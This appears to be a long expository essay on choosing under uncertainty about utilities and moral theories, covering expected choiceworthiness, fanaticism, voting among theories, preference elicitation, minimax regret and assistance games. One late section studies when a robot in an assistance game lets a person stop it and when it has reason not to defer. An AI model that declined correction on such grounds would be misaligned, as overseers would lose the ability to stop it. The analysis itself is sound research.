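She may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Even a convinced utilitarian can be unsure, as Lyons (1999) argues in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*. Suppose two singers sound best if Alice sings high and Barbara low, and fairly good the other way round. If they have settled on the fairly good arrangement, neither can improve the result by changing her part alone, so neither breaks the act-utilitarian rule, yet they would sound better if they swapped. Lyons takes such cases as a reason to doubt that act utilitarianism best promotes welfare, and he thinks it may be practically impossible to find out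 which principle does.

Lyons also suspects that no single principle best expresses the utilitarian idea. If so, there is no answer for the utilitarian to be ignorant of. Preferences that violate the Completeness axiom have the same sort of gap. If a patient has no view about how a scar compares with an itch, further questions won't uncover one.

### Why averaging changes nothing in a single choice

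Suppose the agent has several candidate utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, and gives them probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on. She works out the expected utility of an act under each function and averages the results. Changing the order of the sums gives

Σ cᵢ × [ Σ P(o | a) × Uᵢ(o) ] = Σ P(o | a) × [ Σ cᵢ × Uᵢ(o) ]

The last bracket is each outcome's average utility, so an agent who averages over utility functions makes the same choice as an agent who is certain of the averaged function. This is why the doctor could replace 70 and 90 with 80.

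The rearrangement assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whichever utility function is right. Houlding gives an example where they aren't. A kiosk sells either ice cream or hot dogs, depending on the weather, and the weather also affects which one the customer wants. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, the kiosk always stocks the snack she wants that day, and she values that snack at 10 and the other at 0. Her expected utility from going is 10. If she averaged the utility functions first, she would value each snack at 5 and expect only 5.

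The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced this kind of averaging in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". They were interested in people who make several choices and discover their tastes along the way, which is when the averaging makes a difference. For example, a shopper may buy an unfamiliar brand partly to find out whether she likes it. Houlding reports that Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane tested this idea on three years of American purchases of liquid detergent. A model in which shoppers took account of what they would learn fit the data slightly better than one in which they bought whatever seemed best at the time.

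Cyert and DeGroot were right that the prospect of learning can change the best first choice even if the agent will learn the same thing whatever she does, though Houlding calls this a mistake. Suppose an operation would clear a patient's rash but leave a scar. The operation is worth 100 if he turns out not to mind scars and 50 if he does, with equal probability, while continuing with a cream is worth 70. If he won't find out before deciding, he should have the operation, which is worth 75 on average. If he will find out next week whatever he does, and waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 2, he should wait and have the operation only if he doesn't mind scars. That plan is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 2 = 83. Houlding's claim holds only if the first choice leaves later options and their value unchanged, and his own equations for sequences of choices cover cases where it doesn't.

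### The answer depends on the units

Averaging has a more serious difficulty. Suppose the doctor assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions that disagree about treatments X and Y.

| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Function 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |
| Function 2 multiplied by 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Average after the change | 5 | 10 |

X has the higher average, 5 to 2. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, and if the doctor multiplies function 2 by 5, Y wins by 10 to 5. Any multiplier above 2.5 reverses the result. Adding a constant to function 2 would make no difference, since it would change both averages equally. She therefore needs a common unit for the two functions, but not a common zero. Boutilier (2003) calls the average "expected expected utility" and points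 out that decisions based on it are sensitive in this way to how the utilities are represented.

Researchers who study one person at a time can choose a unit by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utilities that are weighted sums of several criteria, and scales the weights so that either they or their squares add up to 1. Both scalings describe the same preferences for each person, but they can rank policies differently when two people's utilities are averaged. Suppose policy X scores 10 on one criterion and 0 on another, and policy Y scores 5 and 13. One person's utility function counts only the first criterion, and the other's counts both equally. X has the higher average (7.5 against 7) if the weights add up to 1, but Y does (8.9 against 8.5) if their squares add up to 1.

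How consistently people choose doesn't reveal the unit either. Many models of choice assume that people usually pick the better option, and do so more reliably the bigger the difference in utility and the more sensitive they are to it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all of such a person's utilities by a number has the same effect on her choices as multiplying her sensitivity by it. If a patient picks the ointment three times out of four, the difference in utility may be large and her sensitivity low, or the reverse. The paper fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which makes sensitivity measurable on that scale but doesn't establish that two people's best outcomes are equally good.

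### Two ways to fix the scale

Boutilier also looked for conditions under which averaging is sound. The main one, as Houlding describes it, is "extremum equivalence". Every candidate function must have the same best and worst outcomes, and the agent must give the best outcome the same utility under every function, and likewise the worst. Uncertainty about the utilities then works like the first stage of a two-stage gamble, so the ordinary axioms for gambles justify the average.

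The doctor's doubt about relief meets this condition. Whether relief is worth 70 or 90, a cure is best at 100 and death is worst at −1000. Relief is as good as a 0.973 chance of a cure (with death otherwise) if it is worth 70, and a 0.991 chance if it is worth 90. The average is 0.982, which corresponds to a utility of 80. Treatments X and Y fail the condition because the best option under one utility function is the worst under the other. The shopper's choice of fruit also fails it if she may turn out to like bananas either more or less than apples.

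Houlding thinks the condition too strong and proposes another method. The agent compares combinations of an outcome and a set of preferences, and uses the best and worst of these combinations as the ends of the scale. In his medical example, a patient scores treatments from 0 to 1 for speed of recovery and for mildness of side effects. He is unsure whether he cares only about speed or about both equally. He judges that the perfect result, if he cares about both, would be worth 0.7 on a scale that runs from the worst to the perfect result for someone who cares only about speed. The worst result would be worth 0.2. His second utility function therefore runs from 0.2 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 1. (Houlding's worked answer contains a slip, but these are the values his equations require.)

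The choice of scale can change which option is chosen. Suppose one treatment scores 1 for speed and 0 for side effects, while a gentler one scores 0.7 for speed and 1 for side effects. The patient gives the two sets of preferences equal probability. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, the gentler treatment has the higher expected utility, 0.775 against 0.75. On Houlding's scale, the faster treatment has the higher expected utility, 0.725 against 0.66.

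The 0.7 and 0.2 are hard to obtain. Nobody can offer the patient a gamble on which preferences he has, so he must imagine one. Houlding admits that this is far from trivial, and suggests describing each set of preferences in familiar terms, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food". He also concedes that the task may become impossible with many candidate functions. Boutilier's condition avoids these imagined gambles only by assuming their result, which is that the same amount is at stake under each function.

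### Comparing one person with another

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, separate three kinds of comparison. Comparisons of levels concern whether Bob with partial relief is better off than Ann with a cure. Comparisons of units concern whether a cure would do Ann twice as much good as it would do Bob. Comparisons with zero concern whether someone's welfare is positive or negative. The doctor needs only comparisons of units to maximise total welfare in a fixed population. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide these, because it yields a weighted sum without specifying the weights.

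One convention is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If Ann and Bob both value relief as much as a 0.973 chance of a cure with death otherwise, then one dose of drug B adds 0.027 to either one's utility, and they have equal claims to it. But using this convention means assuming that death would be equally bad for both, even if Ann is 20 and Bob is 90. Few people believe that, and a doctor who adopts the convention is still making a moral judgement.

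The doctor might instead average over her uncertainty. Suppose she thinks that one of Ann's units is equally likely to be worth ten of Bob's or a tenth of one. Measured in Bob's units, the 30 points that Ann would gain from the drug are worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 3 = 151.5 on average, against Bob's 30, so Ann should get it. Measured in Ann's units, the same calculation gives Bob 151.5 and Ann 30, so Bob should get it. The doctor's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but she holds Bob's unit fixed across the two hypotheses in the first and Ann's in the second. To average properly, she needs a third unit that means the same under both hypotheses, and she didn't have one to begin with.

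### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Moral theories raise the same problem in a harder form. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2014 that someone unsure which theory is right should *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an act, and credence is how much the agent believes the theory. The rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

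EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

where c(t) is the credence in theory *t* and t(a) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* according to it.

Szabo and colleagues illustrate the rule with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, someone has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is an even chance that they are at home. The robot's utilitarian theory gives −1 for going left and −2 for going right, because two people are expected to be in the left-hand room. Its deontological theory, which demands the rescue of anyone in evident danger, gives −10,000 for left and −1,000 for right. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology:

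- left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

So the agent goes right because of deontology, a theory it almost entirely rejects, and it would do so as long as its credence in deontology was above about 1 in 9,000. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues define a method as *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories an agent starts with, someone could add others with a total credence of at most *k* that would determine the decision. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every *k* above zero.

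The proof is sound, but being swayed by an unlikely hypothesis isn't always a fault. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure of condition 1 should still avoid drug B because of the remaining 5 per cent, and that doesn't make her a fanatic. The robot has a similar reason for caution if breaking a duty might really be thousands of times worse than losing a life is on the utilitarian theory. The doctor, however, can justify giving death a utility of −1000, because the patient would risk death rather than settle for partial relief only if the chance of a cure were at least 0.973. Nothing comparable supports the deontological figure of −10,000, which Szabo and colleagues call a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation. If the deontological figures are divided by 10,000, the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues reply that such differences in magnitude can't be "normalised away", because more is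 at stake according to some theories, such as those that forbid torture whatever the consequences. That is a fair description of those theories, but it doesn't establish how to convert their utilities to the utilitarian scale.

### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. With a trimmed mean, the agent sorts the theories by how they rate an act, discards the lowest and highest, up to a credence of *k* at each end, and averages the rest. If *k* is 0.1, the robot discards deontology and goes left. With a median, it uses the middle rating, which has half of the credence on either side, and again goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median is never fanatical, and that the trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above *k*.

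Both methods achieve this by ignoring some of the utilities. Under a trimmed mean with *k* = 0.1, deontology has no influence at a credence of 0.10 but determines the robot's choice at 0.11. Under the median, any theory with a credence above one half determines the choice. If the robot had a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which the left-hand room was slightly better, and 0.49 in one on which going there was a catastrophe, it would still go left. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and favour moderate trimming.

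Medians and trimmed means don't solve the problem of scale, and in one respect they make it worse, because anyone who uses them has to compare the theories' levels as well as their units. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first rates act *a* at 0 and act *b* at 5, the second rates them at 4 and 3, and the third rates them at 10 and 1. The medians are 4 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so an agent who uses medians chooses *a*. Subtracting 10 from both of the second theory's ratings leaves its preferences unchanged, and would not affect a choice based on expected choiceworthiness. But the medians become 0 and 1, so the agent chooses *b*.

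### Giving each theory an equal say

If theories have no common scale, the agent can use a fair procedure instead of averaging their utilities. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, start from the principle that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it and not on the size of the utilities it assigns. They tested two versions of this principle with learning agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

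In *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes, scaled by the agent's credence in that theory. The theories are modelled as players in a game who learn to cast their votes to get the outcomes they favour. In the ordinary trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley was heading for two people or a great many, because each theory had no later decision to save votes for and used its whole budget. When the agent faced two such dilemmas in a row, the theories saved some votes and the number of people began to affect the result.

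Nash voting also ruled out compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number. Utilitarianism ranked pushing highest, deontology ranked doing nothing highest, and diverting was acceptable under both. Apart from minor glitches, the agent never diverted the trolley.

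*Variance voting* allows for compromise. The agent measures how widely each theory's ratings vary and divides them by that spread (the standard deviation). With ten people on the main track and equal credences, the calculation for this dilemma taken alone is as follows:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian rating | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological rating | −4 | −1 | 0 |
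| Utilitarian vote | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average vote | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Diverting is the preferred option. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents use the average spread of a theory's utilities over all the situations they may meet, so a theory has more influence in situations where its utilities are more spread out than usual.

The weakness of variance voting is that adding an option nobody wants can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley from ten people to one and, with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, does so. Now add a button that harms 300 people. Both theories reject it, but it stretches the utilitarian ratings far more than the deontological ones, so the utilitarian difference between one victim and ten almost disappears after scaling. Within this one dilemma, the agent would now need a credence of at least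 0.77 in utilitarianism to divert the trolley, so it does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their trained agents. Scaling each theory's ratings to run from 0 to 1 has the same fault, with almost the same threshold, but Nash voting does not.

Ecoffet and Lehman trace the trade-off to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It shows that a voting method that doesn't use chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate. The theorem doesn't apply to expected choiceworthiness when the theories share a real common scale, because expected choiceworthiness then compares how strong the theories' preferences are, which Arrow's voters don't reveal. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore suggest combining comparable theories by expected choiceworthiness first, and voting only among the rest. They also allow that a common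 scale may be hard but not impossible to find, and that researchers might infer one from people's judgements about cases.

### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that doesn't use credences. Instead, the people responsible for the system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed. The planner works with an MDP in which outcomes can be evaluated differently under each theory, either with a number or with a yes or no. It checks each possible outcome of a plan for objections in hindsight. There is an objection under a theory if, by that theory's standards, another plan could have led to a better outcome and was also the better prospect beforehand. The planner adds up the probabilities of these objections and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

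Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals, the expected number of deaths between him and Carla is 0.5. Waiting therefore violates a utilitarian theory whenever Hal dies, while stealing violates a theory that forbids theft whatever happens. If the two theories rank equally and Hal must either steal at once or wait, the expected number of violations is 1 for stealing and 0.84 for waiting, so he should wait.

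This needs no common scale, but only because the planner considers how likely a theory is to count against a plan, and not how bad the plan is under that theory. The planner would give the same answer if the insulin belonged to a warehouse with plenty to spare instead of to the neighbour, as long as Hal's chance of dying while he waited stayed the same and stealing remained the better prospect for him. Ranking one theory above another doesn't solve this, because the planner then ignores the lower theory whenever the higher one rates the plan even slightly better than the alternative. The lower theory affects the choice only when the higher one rates the options equally.

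### Credences that change with the act

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) keep expected choiceworthiness but let the credences in moral theories depend on the circumstances. They argue that a small robot in a burning building should give less weight to utilitarian judgements that rest on distant consequences, because it can't predict those consequences well. Some acts are harder to evaluate than others, so the credence in a theory can differ from act to act.

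In their example, the left-hand room holds scarce insulin that may save many lives, and the right-hand room holds one patient. Act utilitarianism rates left at 1 and right at 0. A "two-level" utilitarianism, which follows useful rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, rates left at 4 and right at 3. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory. For each room, it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 if the theory's rating depends on a difficult calculation. Every rating does except the two-level theory's rating of the right-hand room, which comes from its rule about saving lives. Rescaled to sum to 1, the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4 for left but 0.13 and 0.87 for right. Left scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and right scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right, although both theories prefer left.

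Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such methods can overrule a unanimous preference, and defend this result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. But this comparison weakens their defence, because a woman choosing between departments should look at the rates for each department. Similarly, a robot that prefers left on every theory it takes seriously has no reason to go right.

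The method also depends on the zero point of each theory's utility scale. If the rooms' utilities under act utilitarianism were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the left-hand room would win by 8.2 to 3.9. Szabo and Modgil's underlying concern, that the robot predicts poorly, is doubt about facts. The robot can deal with it by lowering its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save, instead of its confidence in a theory it applies badly. The right-hand room might then have the higher utility under the theories.

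### When there is no fact to find

All these methods assume that outcomes have exact utilities for the agent to be uncertain about. If a patient's preferences are incomplete, relief has no exact utility for him, so it makes no sense to assign a probability of 0.5 to its being worth 70. A more cautious approach keeps the whole range of utilities that fit the preferences he does have and applies the liberal rule from the bednet case, which permits an act unless another is better throughout the range.

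If relief is worth between 70 and 90 and condition 1 has a probability of 0.98, this rule permits both drug A and drug B. If that probability is 0.5, it permits only A. Treatments X and Y are both permissible whatever number function 2 is multiplied by, so the rule needs no common unit. The drawback, as Houlding notes, is that the agent may have no complete ranking of her options.

A series of permissible choices can also leave her worse off. Suppose she has X, worth 10 under function 1 and 0 under function 2. She may swap it for Y, worth 0 and 4, and then swap Y for a slightly spoiled version of X, worth 9 and −1. The rule permits each swap because neither option is better under both functions, but she ends up with something worse than X under both. To avoid this, she has to remember that she once had X and refuse the second swap, so what she may choose depends on her past as well as on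 her options.

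## Learning the utilities before acting

An agent who doesn't know the utilities can often learn more about them before she acts, by asking the person concerned or watching what he does. Both take time and effort, so she needs to know how much the information is worth.

### What a question is worth

In the choice between treatments X and Y, two utility functions are equally likely to be right. If the agent has to choose without knowing which one is right, she picks X, which is worth 5 on average. If she finds out first, she picks X under function 1 and gets 10, or Y under function 2 and gets 4, so she expects 7. Finding out raises her expected utility by 2, so she should ask if asking lowers it by less than that.

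Asking a patient how much relief is worth is useful only if the answer might change what the doctor prescribes. The doctor who is 98 per cent sure of condition 1 values drug B at 78. If relief is equally likely to be worth 70 or 90, she prescribes drug A without asking, and expects 80. If she asks, she will prescribe B if the answer is 70 and A if it is 90, and expects 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 90 = 84, so the question is worth 4. If the possible values were 80 and 90, she would prescribe A whatever the patient told her, and the question would be worth nothing.

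The value of a question also depends on the common scale. If we multiply function 2 by 5, the agent expects 10 from choosing Y without asking and 15 from choosing after she learns the answer, so the answer is worth 5 instead of 2. She therefore needs a common scale to decide whether finding out is worthwhile, even though she can choose without one once she knows which function is right.

### Asking only what matters

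Decision analysts usually measure utilities with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but this is slow. The example in Chajewska and Koller's *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000) is prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. That makes 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could assess about ten outcomes an hour, and practitioners said inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people tired.

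Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, designed a program that asks far fewer questions. It starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from a database of earlier patients, and then repeats four steps:

1. Work out the average utility of each outcome and find the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, the program draws many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best plan for each, and averages how far the current plan falls short.
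3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value, update the distribution and start again.

The program could use any odds in its gambles, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that it need only consider odds at which two plans are equally good. Suppose the doctor thinks relief is equally likely to be worth anything from 70 to 90. Her best question is whether the patient would prefer relief to a gamble with a 0.98 chance of a cure and a 0.02 chance of death, which amounts to asking whether he would prefer drug A to drug B. This question is worth 1.6 points, while a question that splits the range in the middle, at 80, is worth 1.5.

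They tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. The women could have an early test, a later one that is less accurate but less likely to cause a miscarriage, or none, and could then decide whether to end the pregnancy. The program learned its starting distribution from four fifths of the women and advised the rest. Utilities ran from 0 to 1. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages.

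| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions in any case | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were usually enough, and most were easy to answer because the odds were far from the point where the woman would be indifferent. But the answers came from stored utility functions, so they had none of the errors that fatigue or confusion can cause. The program also treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out a woman's true utilities. It gives every woman's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0, which assumes that the difference between them is equally important under each candidate function.

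### Planning a series of questions

The program values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows how this can go wrong. In his example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, which are worth about 0.95 each to her, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The system hasn't been told which pair she likes. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or take a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

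If the user says she likes outcome 6, her other favourite is outcome 5 or outcome 1. Guessing the pair is then worth 0.95 if right and 0.5 if wrong, or 0.725 on average, so the safe outcome is still better. Since no single answer changes the decision, a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. This is the same mistake the doctor made by looking only one test ahead. If the answers are reliable, three questions at most will identify the pair, and asking them is worth at least 0.89 after deducting Boutilier's 0.02 per question.

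Boutilier therefore treats the interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and the system can either ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision, which ends the interview. Each answer has some probability of being wrong, so a mistaken answer no longer rules out the user's true utility function. Solving POMDPs exactly is intractable in general, and this one has infinitely many hidden states because utilities can take any value between 0 and 1. On a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's approximate method needed over three hours of computing in advance, but then chose each question in a fraction of a second. The method sometimes asked nonsensical questions or went round in loops.

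Uncertainty about utilities thus makes the computing problem harder. If the doctor is also unsure of the patient's condition, each hidden state must specify both the condition and the utility function, so two conditions and ten candidate functions make 20 states. An agent can plan what to ask to learn the utilities, but this planning takes computation that the agent may not have.

### Minimax regret

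The agent may also have no good probabilities for the utility functions. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, propose a rule that needs only the set of functions that might be right. The regret of an act *a* under a utility function *u* is

regret(a, u) = (highest expected utility of any act under *u*) − (expected utility of *a* under *u*)

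The agent finds each act's largest regret under any function in the set, and picks the act for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose the doctor is 98 per cent sure of condition 1 and knows only that relief is worth between 70 and 90. Drug A's largest regret is 78 − 70 = 8, which occurs if relief is worth 70. Drug B's is 90 − 78 = 12, which occurs if relief is worth 90. She should prescribe A, and she will then lose at most 8 points of expected utility through not knowing what relief is worth.

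That guarantee is the rule's main advantage. The program for prenatal testing kept the average loss small, but one case lost 0.28. Boutilier and colleagues report that companies using such software for purchasing want a firm limit on the savings they might miss, even if they are unlikely to miss any. They also argue that limits on utilities are much easier to obtain than a believable probability distribution over them.

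Minimax regret can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each value is. If the doctor were 99 per cent sure that relief was worth 70 and gave 90 only a 1 per cent chance, the average value of relief would be 70.2 and she should prescribe B, but minimax regret would still favour A. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few more questions usually reduce the largest regret to a low level, which is a good defence when someone is available to answer them.

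An option that nobody chooses can also affect the result. Suppose a third treatment, Z, is worth −5 under function 1 and 12 under function 2.

| | Value under functions 1 and 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 and 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Y | 0 and 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | −5 and 12 | | 15 |

Adding Z changes the choice from X to Y. Multiplying function 2 by 5 would also change the choice to Y, even without Z, because X's largest regret would rise to 20. The rule therefore still needs the functions to share a common unit.

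Choosing questions cautiously also causes problems. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, first tried asking the question whose least helpful answer would reduce regret the most. This often stalled because every question had a possible answer that would not reduce regret. The best method they tested weights each possible answer by its probability. These probabilities are used only to choose questions, so the limit on regret holds even if they are wrong.

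When choices come in sequence, unknown utilities can multiply the plans an agent must consider. An agent who knows her utilities can work backward through a decision tree and keep only the best plan at each choice. Otherwise, she must keep every plan that might be best. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny report that some trees of depth *d* have on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵈ such plans, or about 65,000 at depth four and four billion at depth five. Their program therefore asks the agent questions as it works backward. At each choice, it continues until the largest possible regret from one plan is small enough, then drops the other plans. If the agent will accept a total loss of 2 points over four successive choices, the program can allow a loss of up to half a point at each.

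### Assistance games

People can also reveal their utilities by what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which rewards would make it sensible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot should not simply adopt the inferred rewards as its own, since a robot that did this after observing someone who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. They propose what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The machine aims to maximise the person's utility, whatever that turns out to be.

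One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to behave this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but she teaches the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

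Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove three general results:

- **The game reduces to a POMDP.** Its hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, and the robot needs to remember only its beliefs about θ. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information, but it can still be intractable.
- **A robot that has stopped learning should act on the average reward.** This is the rule of averaging over utility functions, so the possible rewards need a common scale.
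- **Doing a task well is not always the best way to teach it.** In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better when the simulated person gave instructive demonstrations instead of expert ones.

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot is about to start a treatment that is equally safe to start now or later. The treatment is worth 40 to the patient with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4, and no treatment is worth 0. If the robot goes ahead without waiting, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12. If it waits for the patient to decide, and he knows what the treatment is worth to him, he will refuse it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 40 = 24. The robot therefore gains 12 from the information in his decision.

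The online post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* stresses that the proof of this kind of deference holds only under certain conditions. A robot that is already certain of θ gains nothing by waiting. If the patient makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 24 − 36*e*, which is less than 12 when *e* is above one third. The robot may also have a reason not to wait if it has seen a test result that the patient hasn't, even if the patient reasons perfectly from what he knows.

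### When the machine misreads the person

A machine can learn from behaviour only if it has a reasonable model of how people act on their wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and found that it did best when it assumed something between random and perfect behaviour. It learned nothing when it assumed the behaviour was random, and when it assumed the behaviour was perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same actions.

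*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a mistaken assumption can leave a person with no way to correct a machine. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build either an L or another shape, and only the person knows which. At one point, the next block can go on top or at the side for the L, but must go at the side for the other shape. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and therefore chooses at random between equally good moves.

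Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.3 for it. If she puts a block at the side, Bayes's rule raises the probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.46. The robot still considers the L more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which makes the same shape. She can't prevent an L whenever the robot's initial probability for it is above two thirds.

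Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats her move as a message. It infers that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. The researchers prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies when each goal has its own distinguishing action. They argue that it also makes the robot more responsive to people who don't reason this way. However, the robot may misread a move that wasn't meant as a message. A person who wants an L but puts a block at the side without thinking will now get the wrong shape.

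Larger problems need approximation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier work considered fewer than 20 possible goals. A neural network predicts the design and the person's next actions, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. A simulated person working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of a house. With the assistant, the person took 158 actions and the two completed 80 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning method gave no useful help.

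The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and a player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. These results show that an assistant can be useful even when the assistance game is far too large to solve exactly. But this assistant had a good model of human players and a large set of typical houses to learn from. Each correct block also counted for one point, so the problem of putting different utilities on a common scale didn't arise.

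*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a fast method can guarantee when a person and a machine play repeatedly. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the machine sees only her action before responding. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The paper gives methods that run in polynomial time and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would earn. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP, which most theorists doubt. (RP is a class of yes-or-no questions that fast methods using random choices can answer with a small chance of error.) Because the person always knows her own preference, the difficulty lies entirely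 in computing and coordinating the strategies.

A machine that serves several people also needs a way to compare their utilities, and those people may try to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people choose and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Someone with a mild preference can gain by acting as if it were strong. But to mislead the robot, people must make choices that are worse for themselves while it watches, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this discourages them.

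*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that assistance games assume the person has a utility function to be discovered. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the person may not have one. This matters little for a player with a finished house in mind. But if a patient can't compare a scar with an itch, a machine that keeps observing him may assign a high probability to a trade-off he has never made.

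### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the agent has asked her questions and now has an unbiased estimate of each option's value, meaning that the errors average out to zero. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, she should still expect it to be worth less than she estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. An option usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because she has overestimated it.

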